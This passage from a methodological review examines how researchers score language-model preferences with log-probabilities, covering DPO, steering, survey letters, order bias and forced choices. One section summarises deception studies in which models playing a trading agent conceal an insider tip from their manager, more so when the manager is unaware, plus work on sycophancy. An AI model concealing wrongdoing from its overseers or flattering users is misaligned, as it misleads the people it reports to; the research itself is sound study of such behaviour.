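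*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on the effect of the starting model. Liu, Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings by training it on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, in eleven proportions. They then trained each version again on a new mixture and checked which party's majority answers it chose. After ordinary fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture, every version ended near the middle. With DPO, a balanced mixture left each version close to where it began, and a version with an extreme leaning reached the middle only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the other side.

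These results come from chosen survey options, not from log-probability margins between written answers, but they fit Chen and colleagues' formula. In that formula, DPO adds to the starting margin, so reversing a strong initial preference takes a large change, while a small change is enough when the starting margin is near zero. Liu and colleagues found that models with no strong initial leaning took on the majority view in the DPO data, and that on questions the training covered, their preference for it was even stronger than the majority in the data.

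## Deception and steering experiments: scoring fixed answers during interventions

Preference training adjusts a model's weights all at once, so it is hard to tell much from a shift in its scores about what changed inside. Other researchers make smaller, deliberate changes by switching off one component, retraining part of the network, or steering the model (adding a chosen vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output). Many then score the same fixed answers with and without the change.

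### Why fixed answers suit interventions

To test whether one component pushes a model towards admitting a mistake, a researcher can measure the log-probabilities of a written admission and a written denial after the same prompt. The researcher supplies every token of both answers instead of letting the model generate them, a procedure known as teacher forcing. The researcher subtracts the denial's log-probability from the admission's, then repeats the measurement with the component switched off. If the difference is 1.2 nats with the component and 0.5 without it, the component adds 0.7 nats in favour of admitting.

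Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, make this kind of comparison one component at a time. They found that some components raised the preference score while others lowered it on the same input, and that changing a single component sometimes reversed the outcome in the generated text. The individual effects don't necessarily add up to the total score, because changing one component also affects later ones.

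Scoring fixed answers removes sampling noise, so any difference beyond numerical error comes from the intervention. The score also changes gradually, so it can show effects too small to change the answer the model writes. Each token has its own score, so a researcher can check whether an intervention affected the word that expresses the answer's position or only the words around it. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a token-level comparison of truthful answers and sycophantic ones, which go along with a user's stated belief.

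A score can change for several internal reasons, and Wang and colleagues tried to tell them apart. They identified a small set of neurons associated with sycophancy, and a few directions that capture most of the variation in those neurons' activity. They did the same for repetitive text, then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of each behavior. Ordinary fine-tuning rotated these directions by an average of 25 degrees, and DPO by only 8. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behavior, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses it.

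But DPO also changed the behavior less. The copies that DPO trained towards and away from sycophancy differed by less than 0.04 on both reported behavior measures, compared with 0.44 and 0.32 for fine-tuning. DPO's smaller rotations may just reflect weaker training. A fairer comparison would use DPO and fine-tuning runs that changed the behavior by similar amounts.

### A false answer can be the model's second choice

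Studies of deception often start from a model's false statement. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Yakov Shkolnikov asks how much such a statement proves. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and keeps quiet, which looks like a cover-up, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone.

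Shkolnikov looked for the same problem in two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. He recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before sampling a reply. The sampler discards very improbable tokens, so a false reply was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled reply in five was false. False replies occurred even where the true answer was more probable, since a true "Yes" with a probability of 0.8 still leaves a one-in-five chance of sampling "No".

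The one-in-five figure can include cases where the model miscounted and ranked the false answer first, so it doesn't measure only bad luck in sampling. Shkolnikov treats the answer with the higher probability as the model's preference, but that definition is also open to dispute. A model that gives a falsehood a probability of 0.2 arguably has a real tendency to state it, since the sampler only draws from the probabilities the model supplies. That tendency matters to a user, but it is much weaker evidence that the model was trying to deceive.

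Another experiment shows that a score describes a model only at the moment of scoring. Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly among ten numbered options and to reply only "DONE". He scripted that reply, so every run reached exactly the same internal state and no run could hold a different choice from the others. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had named a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Shifting answers about a secret are therefore not evidence that the model changed its choice, because it may never have made one.

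Shkolnikov tested whether the chance to mislead someone affects a model's answers by adapting a well-known scenario in which an automated trader called Alpha buys shares after a confidential tip. Alpha's manager then asks whether Alpha received non-public information before the announcement. The score is the probability of the concealing answer divided by the combined probability of the concealing and admitting answers. It was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip than when the manager did.

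The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. When concealing the tip meant answering "No", the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When it meant answering "Yes", the effect was 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. A shift towards the word "No" would favour concealment under the first wording and work against it under the second. If each effect is the sum of that shift and a shift in stance, the shift in stance is 33.5 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, and the shift towards "No" is 25.5 and 12. Using only the first wording would therefore have made the shift in stance look nearly twice as large. A follow-up experiment on which aspect of the manager's knowledge mattered was inconclusive.

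Shkolnikov also compared a prompt that gave Alpha a motive for concealment with one that added an explicit instruction to hide the source. The instruction raised the concealing share by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so a motive alone was far from equivalent to a motive with the instruction. When the models reasoned before answering, about 87% of the reasoning texts stated the answer before Shkolnikov scored it, so the score partly measured the model's consistency with what it had just written. After he cut each text off before that point, the differences were 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. The same problem can affect any score taken after a model has reasoned.

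### Scoring the end of the answer

Those experiments used one-word answers. For longer candidates, Shkolnikov adds the log-probability that the reply stops there, much as Ansari did for random numbers:

$$\log P(\text{complete reply}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) + \log P(\text{end} \mid x, y).$$

Without the last term, a short answer can get credit even for longer replies that mean the opposite. Suppose the manager's question has these two candidate answers:

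| | "No" | "Yes, Sally told me" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 5 |
| Probability of the words | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Probability that the reply stops there | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the complete reply | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Mean log-probability of the words | −0.51 | −0.32 |

As a complete reply, the admission is six times as likely as the bare denial. If the researcher leaves out the ending, denial looks three times as likely as admission, because the score for "No" then includes every longer reply that starts with that word. The model rarely stops after "No", and might go on to write "No point denying it, Sally told me".

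Averaging the words' log-probabilities also favours the admission here, but the average leaves out the probability that the model stops after the answer. If the probability of stopping after "No" were 0.95, the complete denial would have a probability of 0.57 and be about three times as likely as the admission. The means would still be −0.51 for the denial and −0.32 for the admission.

Fan and colleagues use the mean log-probability per token in their study of vision-language models that reread their own outdated reasoning. Their main results compare the same two answers under different versions of that reasoning, so any constant advantage from length cancels out. Deleting the outdated evidence produced a shift of 2.07 nats per token, compared with 0.06 for deleting the same amount of other text and 0.07 for deleting the stated final answer. These controls make it unlikely that the models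 were just reacting to a shorter prompt. The mean is a reasonable choice for this purpose, but it can't show how often a model would give either answer. For one model, Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct, reversing the order of the evidence lowered the average margin by 0.14 nats per token but did not change the rate of correct free answers.

### Pooling "acceptable" and "yes"

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, studied how three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters judge whether actions are acceptable, and steered one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in the main experiments. A model can approve of an action by answering "Acceptable" or "Yes", and surface form competition would split the probability between them. Shi therefore adds up the probabilities of both words, with and without a capital letter, and does the same for "Unacceptable" and "No". The score is

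$$m = \log \sum_{t \in \text{approve}} P(t \mid x) - \log \sum_{t \in \text{disapprove}} P(t \mid x).$$

Suppose that "Acceptable" has a probability of 0.10, "Yes" 0.20, "Unacceptable" 0.25 and "No" 0.01. Comparing only "Acceptable" with "Unacceptable" gives a log-probability margin of −0.92, which suggests disapproval. Pooling "Acceptable" with "Yes" and "Unacceptable" with "No" gives totals of 0.30 and 0.26, and a margin of +0.14, which suggests slight approval. Pooling also prevents a change of wording, such as from "No" to "Unacceptable", from looking like a change of judgement. It still leaves out replies such as "It depends". If a tokenizer splits "Unacceptable" into several tokens, the first may also begin other words, so the researcher has to score the whole word.

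The logarithm matters because most judgements were lopsided. In 59% of Shi's test examples, approval had a probability below 0.1, where even a large change in the margin barely changes the probability. For example, if the two pools hold all the probability, raising approval from 0.7% to 8% moves the margin by about 2.5 nats, but disapproval is still much more likely.

Shi found a vector that distinguishes questions about rules from questions about consequences, and tested its effect on ten dilemmas, each asked in both ways. On the consequence questions, adding the vector raised the average margin by 2.61 nats but reversed no judgements. On the rule questions, it reversed three judgements, and accuracy rose from 40% to 70%. Shi argues that the vector does not push the model towards approval in general, because that should have reversed judgements in both groups.

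That doesn't follow, because a uniform rise of 2.6 nats reverses only disapprovals whose margin started between −2.6 and 0. If more of the rule judgements started in that range, the same rise would produce both results. Each item's starting margin would show which explanation is right, and twenty items are too few to settle it from the reversals alone.

### Separating preference from competence

Steering can also damage a model's writing. If a steered model gives a lower probability to a negative restaurant review, it may have become more positive, or it may be losing the ability to write reviews. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, try to separate the two. They treat the probability of each answer as the product of a competence term $u$, which both answers share, and a preference term:

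$$P(y^+ \mid x) = u\,p, \qquad P(y^- \mid x) = u\,(1 - p).$$

Here $y^+$ expresses the target attitude and $y^-$ the opposite one. The assumption is that competence is independent of preference, so that damage to the model's writing lowers both probabilities by the same factor. Dividing one equation by the other removes $u$, and adding them removes $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x), \qquad u = P(y^+ \mid x) + P(y^- \mid x).$$

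The preference measure is the ordinary margin between summed log-probabilities, and the competence measure is the candidate mass. Xu and colleagues report competence as log-odds, $\log(u/(1-u))$. The method works as follows on invented numbers for a positive and a negative review:

| | Before steering | Preference changed | Writing damaged evenly | Writing damaged unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
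| Positive review | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Negative review | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Preference log-odds | 0.69 | 2.20 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Competence log-odds | −3.48 | −3.48 | −5.81 | −6.12 |

The method handles the second and third columns correctly. In the last column, the damage lowers the negative review's score more, perhaps because that review contains rarer words, so the method shows a large change in preference that didn't occur.

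No single pair of answers can contradict the equations, because any two probabilities that add up to less than one can be written as $up$ and $u(1-p)$. But interpreting $u$ as competence can still be wrong. If steering leads a model to write "superb" where it used to write "excellent", the probability of the fixed review falls and so does $u$, even though the writing is as good as before.

One way to test the independence assumption is to disturb a model in a direction unrelated to the attitude being measured. If the assumption holds, the margin should not change, though competence may fall. Shi ran a similar test as a control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that Xu and colleagues used. Two random vectors shifted the margin between approval and disapproval by average absolute amounts of 0.78 and 0.64 nats, compared with 1.72 for the vector chosen to affect moral judgements.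 The chosen vector had more than twice the effect of either random vector, but the random vectors also moved the margin considerably.

Xu and colleagues' evidence is mostly about the shape of the curves. As they increased the steering strength, the preference log-odds first rose in a nearly straight line and then levelled off, while competence peaked near zero steering and declined on both sides. They derived formulas for both curves from the idea that strong steering pushes activations outside the range the model can handle. The formulas usually accounted for more than 95% of the variation, but this fit is less impressive than it sounds because the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and the curves are smooth.

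They also fitted the formulas on training examples and applied them to new ones. On AxBench, a collection of concepts for testing steering, the preference curves for steering vectors still explained 65% to 80% of the variation. For direct changes to the weights, the curves predicted worse than always guessing the average would have. Neither result tests independence, because two quantities can each follow a regular curve and still affect each other.

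The practical results give the split some support. Xu and colleagues designed a training method that raises the probability of both answers, to protect competence, and separately widens the margin between them. A judge model then graded free-form text on the target concept, fluency and instruction following. On AxBench, their method had the best combined grade in four of six comparisons, though some of the leads were tiny. Tracking both quantities therefore seems useful, even if they aren't fully independent.

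Xu and colleagues allow the mean of the token log-probabilities to replace their sum when answers differ in length, but this can make the competence measure undefined. The geometric means of the token probabilities can add up to more than 1 across answers, and the formula then includes the logarithm of a negative number. The margin between the mean log-probabilities is still defined.

### Replies the model would not have started

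Teacher forcing supplies the opening words of a reply, and a model may be good at finishing a reply that it would never begin. This difference is easy to see in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters, called conditional policies because their behavior depends on the prompt. Each prompt is a science question labelled A or B. Alice answers the A questions correctly and refuses the B questions, while Bob does the reverse. Every reply begins with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", and after this training the model gave each name a probability of about one half.

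Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to A questions only. The model learned to reply as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

In another version, with Gemma 3 4B and no labels, Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, and Bob again did the reverse. The model answered 72.9% of the science questions correctly when its reply began with the supplied words "I am Alice", and 36.5% when it wrote the whole reply itself. After reinforcement learning on the reading questions, it answered none of the science questions. A score that starts after the supplied name measures how well the model can answer as Alice, but not how often it would write that name itself.

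Including the name in the score helps, but taking the mean over tokens can hide the name's low probability. Suppose that in a ten-token reply the name "Alice" has a log-probability of −7 and the other nine tokens are almost certain. The model would write this reply about once in 1,100 attempts, but the mean is about −0.7, the same as if every token had a probability of about one half. Token-by-token scores show that the name is what makes the reply unlikely.

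An accurate probability for the name isn't enough to predict what the model writes, which also depends on the temperature. Barzdukas and colleagues expected accuracy on the A questions to double as the probability of "Alice" rose from one half to one, but it rose only from 40% to 63%. They attribute this to measuring accuracy at temperature zero, where the model always writes its most probable token. For example, if "Alice" has a probability of 0.55 on 65% of the questions and 0.45 on the rest, the average is 0.515, but at temperature zero the model replies as Alice on 65% of the questions. If Alice is right 62% of the time, accuracy is 40% at temperature zero and 32% when the model samples from its probabilities.

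The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers tracked the names during reinforcement learning. The main text refers to log-probabilities, but an appendix describes counting names in replies written at temperature zero. The explanation works only if they used log-probabilities. Preliminary runs at temperature 1 support it, since accuracy on the A questions rose from 30% to 60%.

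## Opinion surveys and value rankings: answer letters, forced choices and free answers

In opinion surveys, the scored reply may be a single letter. A researcher shows the model a pollster's question with lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters at the point where the answer should start. Here too, the method can score replies the model would never begin, because many chat models would start with something other than a letter.

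### From four letters to an opinion

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) applied answer-token scoring to OpinionQA, a collection of questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, they took the log-probability of every option letter as the next token and rescaled these into shares, as for a pair of answers. For example, log-probabilities of −1.0, −1.5, −3.0 and −4.0 become shares of 56%, 34%, 8% and 3%. They then compared these shares with the answers of different groups of Americans. A model is a good match for a group if its share for each option is close to the percentage of the group that chose it.

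At the time, OpenAI's interface returned at most 100 log-probabilities and AI21's at most 10, so when an answer letter was missing from the list, Santurkar and colleagues had to estimate a bound on its probability.

### When the likeliest letter is not the written answer

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared models' most likely option letters with their written answers. They tested six chat models, since replaced by newer ones: Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each asked ten times with the options shuffled, and the exam questions of MMLU. For every question, they recorded the most likely option letter at the first position of the reply and had the model write a full reply at temperature zero.

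Searching the replies for a pattern such as "C." identified the chosen option in only 55% of cases, so the researchers labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier reached 99% accuracy on the rest.

On the opinion questions, the most likely option letter differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. At temperature zero, a reply that starts with an option letter must start with the most likely one, so the mismatches come mainly from replies that start some other way. Some began with a preamble such as "Sure! Based on the information provided", and others were refusals, often on the grounds that the model has no personal opinions. The smallest model refused 51.4% of the time and the largest less than 10%. Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch, but a considerable share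 remained with refusals excluded.

A preamble can cause a mismatch. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 as its first token, C 0.05 and A 0.03. The letter method records C. But after "Sure! I would choose option", the model might give A a probability of 0.70, so a user would usually read A. The two letters together had a probability of only 0.08 at the first position, and their order there had little to do with the model's eventual answer.

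Mismatches fell for five of the six models as the instruction tightened from "select ONE of the listed options" to a demand to start with a single letter. Showing the models an example of the format usually produced more mismatches than the strict instruction did. The example used placeholder options and ended in "Answer: C". With it, the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Opinion questions, unlike exam questions, have no correct answer for an example to show, so any example favours one letter arbitrarily.

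### Typos, shuffled options and extra options

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested which kind of answer is more consistent when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They added typos to MMLU questions, scrambled letters, swapped words and shuffled the options. They measured consistency by the entropy of a model's repeated answers, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 2 bits if the answers are spread evenly over four options. The table shows the results for shuffled options alongside accuracy on the original questions.

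| Model | Letter and text differ | Accuracy, first letter | Accuracy, written answer | Entropy, first letter | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

First-letter and written answers were equally consistent where they usually agreed, but written answers were more accurate and more stable where the two often disagreed. The same pattern appeared when the researchers added three options, "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". The first-letter answer then changed on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Llama 2 and Gemma models, much more often than the written answer. For Mistral, both changed on about a quarter of questions.

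Part of the problem is reading the wrong token. Llama 2 always began with a token for a space, and Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving a letter. Reading Llama's second token and Gemma's third made the letters slightly more robust, but still less robust than the written answers. Even after correction with PriDe, a method that estimates how much a model favours each letter and removes that tendency, the letters showed more order bias than the written answers for Gemma and the smaller Llama.

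Refusals make the written answers look somewhat more consistent than they are, because a model that refuses every version of a question counts as perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios section, and its written answers were scored as completely free of order bias. The effect is probably larger on opinion questions, about half of which the same model refused. Stability under rewording is desirable in a measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the measure reflects an opinion.

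### Reading the probability in a better place

The mismatch varies too much between models for a single figure to describe the method. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) drew 100 free-form replies to each OpinionQA question from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and compared the chosen options with the log-probabilities. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to make them match, averaged only 0.034, so for that model and prompt the log-probabilities were a reliable substitute for sampling.

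Researchers can also supply the start of the reply and read the answer letter that follows. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) found that this raised exam accuracy for every model tested, by 6.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.3 for Phi-4 14B. This prefilling worked better than telling the model to answer only with one of the options.

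The gain did not carry over fully to surveys. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, gave models descriptions of real people from American and German surveys and had them predict each person's answers. They compared eight ways of getting a prediction, using ten open models and 32 million simulated answers. Because they were simulating real respondents, not looking for the models' own opinions, they could check every prediction. They also tested whether each method gave the same answer with and without letters on the options, and with the options in reverse order. The table shows the agreement among these versions for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

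| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First token, with only the options' tokens allowed | 0.53 |
| Stated probabilities for all options | 0.60 |
| Choice restricted to the options, inside a fixed data format | 0.74 |
| Free answer, which the same model then classifies | 0.76 |

The restricted choice also predicted people's votes better than first-token probabilities did. Its F1, an accuracy measure that here gives every option equal weight, was higher by 0.15 for the 2016 US election and by 0.24 and 0.22 for two German elections. On questions about social change, the difference was not significant. Some of the gap arose because invalid first tokens counted as wrong answers. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against all methods based on token probabilities.

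That advice may be too broad. The restricted choice also depends on token probabilities, since at temperature zero the model picks the most probable permitted continuation. But the model makes this choice inside a structured format, of a kind that Ahnert and colleagues think instruction training has made familiar. The problem may therefore come more from reading probabilities at the first position of a chat reply than from using probabilities at all.

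None of these experiments tests whole-completion scoring. When a researcher scores two written-out answers, the model doesn't have to link a letter to an option, and the score covers the words that express the position. We therefore can't assume that the 66% mismatch rate applies to the animal-welfare pairs or any other set of full answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only first tokens, but they suspect that scoring whole candidates has similar problems and call for direct comparisons with text the model writes. Their suspicion is plausible because a model that nearly always opens with a disclaimer would hardly ever give either written-out answer. The order of the two scores may then be as uninformative as the order of A and C when the reply would start with "Sure".

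### Order bias

The order and labels of the options can matter more than their content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. They presented the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders when there were too many, and kept the letters in alphabetical order. For a question with $k$ options they define A-bias as

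$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{the model picks the option labelled A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where the probability is an average over the orders. If a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.8 on a two-option question, whichever answer it stands for, its A-bias is 0.3.

Every model had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled A, and the bias was strongest in the smaller models. GPT-2 appeared to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population depending only on the order of the two answers to the question about a person's sex.

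The usual remedy is to ask the question with the answers in every order and average the results, but this removes only part of the distortion. In a simple model with two answers, let $s$ be the log-odds in favour of answer X that come from its content, and let $b$ be the bonus in log-odds for whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of X are then $s + b$ when it comes first and $s - b$ when it comes second.

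| | X first | X second | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order bias ($s = 0.5$, $b = 0$) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Moderate bias ($s = 0.5$, $b = 2$) | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| Strong bias ($s = 0.5$, $b = 5$) | 99.6% | 1.1% | 50.3% |

The average still favours X, but only slightly when the order bias is strong. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover $s$ exactly if the bonus is the same in both positions and doesn't depend on the content.

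The main result of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues is that, after averaging over answer orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, regardless of the census figures. A model with uniform answers will seem to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, and the researchers found that this explains many apparent matches between models and demographic groups. But near-uniform averages don't prove that the models had no leaning, because strong order bias would also flatten the averages of a model with a weak leaning.

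The size of the bias is well established, but researchers still disagree about its source and direction. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, one experiment that moved the letters to different positions found that the letter mattered more than the position, while other studies report a preference for the last option. A careful design therefore varies both the letter and the position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presented each pair in both orders equally often, labelled the items with random letters and used four versions of the instructions.

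Order bias also varies among models. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates what models would pay for features such as a better view. In its tests, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose it, and GPT-4o showed little or no order bias.

Larger models can still be very sensitive to order when the options are hard to tell apart. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models judge pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length. Under forced choice, swapping the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs in the best case and 53% in the worst. In seven of eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom changed which position it favoured.

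Zarei and colleagues suggest that models choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. The evidence is indirect, since the pairs with reversed verdicts were hardly more alike than the others. If they are right, asking in both orders not only cancels the position bias but also identifies the pairs on which the model has no preference independent of order.

In whole-completion scoring, the researcher scores each answer separately after the same prompt, so the order of the answers can't bias the result unless the prompt lists them.

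### Forcing an answer

Letting a model write freely avoids the problems with letters, but the reply may not take a side. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The prompt listed the four answers but didn't require the model to choose one. Four of the models never did, and the newer version of GPT-3.5 did once. An early Mistral 7B chose an answer most often, 75.8% of the time.

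The researchers read 100 of the replies that chose no option. In 95% of them the model emphasized that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63% it argued both sides. Only 6% were outright refusals. In 22% the model argued for one side, so a reply that the questionnaire would count as invalid can still reveal a leaning.

When the prompt demanded a choice, GPT-3.5 made one at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 hardly ever did, even when the prompt claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job. The forced answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. Across ten paraphrases of the opening question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. Both models stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quadrant of the political compass, but their positions within it moved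 by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

Röttger and colleagues object that a side that a model takes only under pressure is poor evidence of its values, but they accept that most models can't take the test without such pressure. One argument for forcing a choice is that researchers who want to compare twenty models need each of them to answer the same question. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of which films models favour, argues that post-training teaches models to hedge when asked open questions about value, and that pairwise choices reveal leanings that the hedging hides. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the fixed format because its experiments needed millions of replies, and free-form answers would have cost too much. It also cites evidence that the direction of a model's political leaning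 is similar across questionnaires.

Free answers also lose data unevenly. A model may readily choose between a useful task and a harmful one but decline to choose between two harmful ones. The researcher then learns least about the order of the options the model ranks lowest, and forcing a choice provides the missing comparisons.

These arguments for forced choices are sound as long as the conclusion is limited to which side a model takes when it has to take one. That is what matters for a system used to pick products or grade essays, and it allows a fair comparison between two models under the same constraint. A forced choice doesn't show that either model would volunteer the view in conversation.

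### Ranking sixteen values

Forced choices can also change how the values a model endorses appear to relate to the choices it makes. *Mind the Gap* compared two rankings of 16 values for 24 models. The values, which include truthfulness, privacy and creativity, come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their models.

For the stated ranking, *Mind the Gap* asked models which of two values should take priority when they conflict. It presented every pair in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions per model, and ranked each value by the share of decided comparisons it won. For the revealed ranking, the models chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, such as one in which an AI system monitors a clinical trial. A language model had identified the values that support each action. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and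 a loss for those behind the other, and the Elo system used for chess players converted these results into ratings. The choices are still answers about imagined situations, and they may not predict what a model does with real tools.

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between a value's two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

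The result depended strongly on whether the models could also answer that two options were equal or that the choice depends.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

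With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's two ranks typically differ by 5.8 places (root-mean-square), only slightly less than the 6.5 expected from unrelated rankings. At 0.7, the typical difference is 3.6 places. Both correlations came from the same model and dilemmas, and only the permitted answers to the abstract questions differed.

*Mind the Gap* attributes the improvement to the neutral option filtering out the noise that forced answers add to the ranking when a model has no clear priority. This is plausible, but the filter also removes data. A model that answers neutrally 95% of the time leaves 60 of its 1,200 answers for ranking 16 values, which form 120 pairs, and the study excluded only models with neutrality rates above 99%. The collapse in the last row may also be due more to a lack of decided dilemmas than to a conflict between what models say and what they choose.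 Some models, including the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 families, still usually chose an action when they could abstain, but Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models hardly ever did.

The relation between consistency and capability also depended on which answers were permitted. Among the 16 models with a score on a general index of capability, more capable models had rankings that matched more closely when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58, p = 0.02). There was no significant relation when both sets of questions forced a choice (−0.2) or when neither did (−0.04). A researcher who used only one of these designs could have reported its result as a fact about how models develop.

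The study also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking as a list of priorities to follow in the dilemmas. This improved the match for a few small models but worsened it for many others, including every Claude model tested. The stated rankings evidently don't work well as instructions, at least with 16 values to weigh.

Adding a neutral option can make answers less consistent. When Zarei and colleagues let their judges call two summaries equal, verdicts changed more often when the summaries were swapped in six of eight settings, partly because judges chose "equal" in one order and a winner in the other. In one setting, DeepSeek V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its rate of inconsistent verdicts rose from 53% to 70%. The option helped reliably only when judges assessed one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis first. Inconsistency then fell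 by between 44% and 65%, but the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons.

### A margin always has a winner

Like a forced choice, a log-probability margin between two fixed answers can't show that a model would decline to choose. Two sums of log-probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the margin almost always favours one answer. The table below shows three imaginary models that can endorse a view, reject it or decline to take a side, with a single wording for each response.

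| | Usually takes a side | Usually declines | Almost always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of endorsing | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0009 |
| Probability of rejecting | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.00001 |
| Probability of declining | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.99909 |
| Margin (nats) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 4.50 |

The first two models have the same margin, although one takes a side nine times in ten and the other about once in eleven. The third has by far the widest margin but endorses the view less than once in a thousand replies. Treating small margins as neutral would therefore misclassify the first and third models. The margin also stays the same when training makes a model more reluctant to take sides, if the training lowers both probabilities by the same factor.

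Candidate mass would reveal the problem when the candidates are one-word answers, but not when they are full sentences. Adding a neutral sentence as a third candidate helps a little, but its score depends on its length and wording, as any candidate's does. Röttger and colleagues found the neutral replies in their study so varied that even a longer list of options could not easily have covered them. A more dependable check is to sample free replies to the same questions and report the proportion that take a side along with the margin.

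### One choice, many choices or a stated distribution

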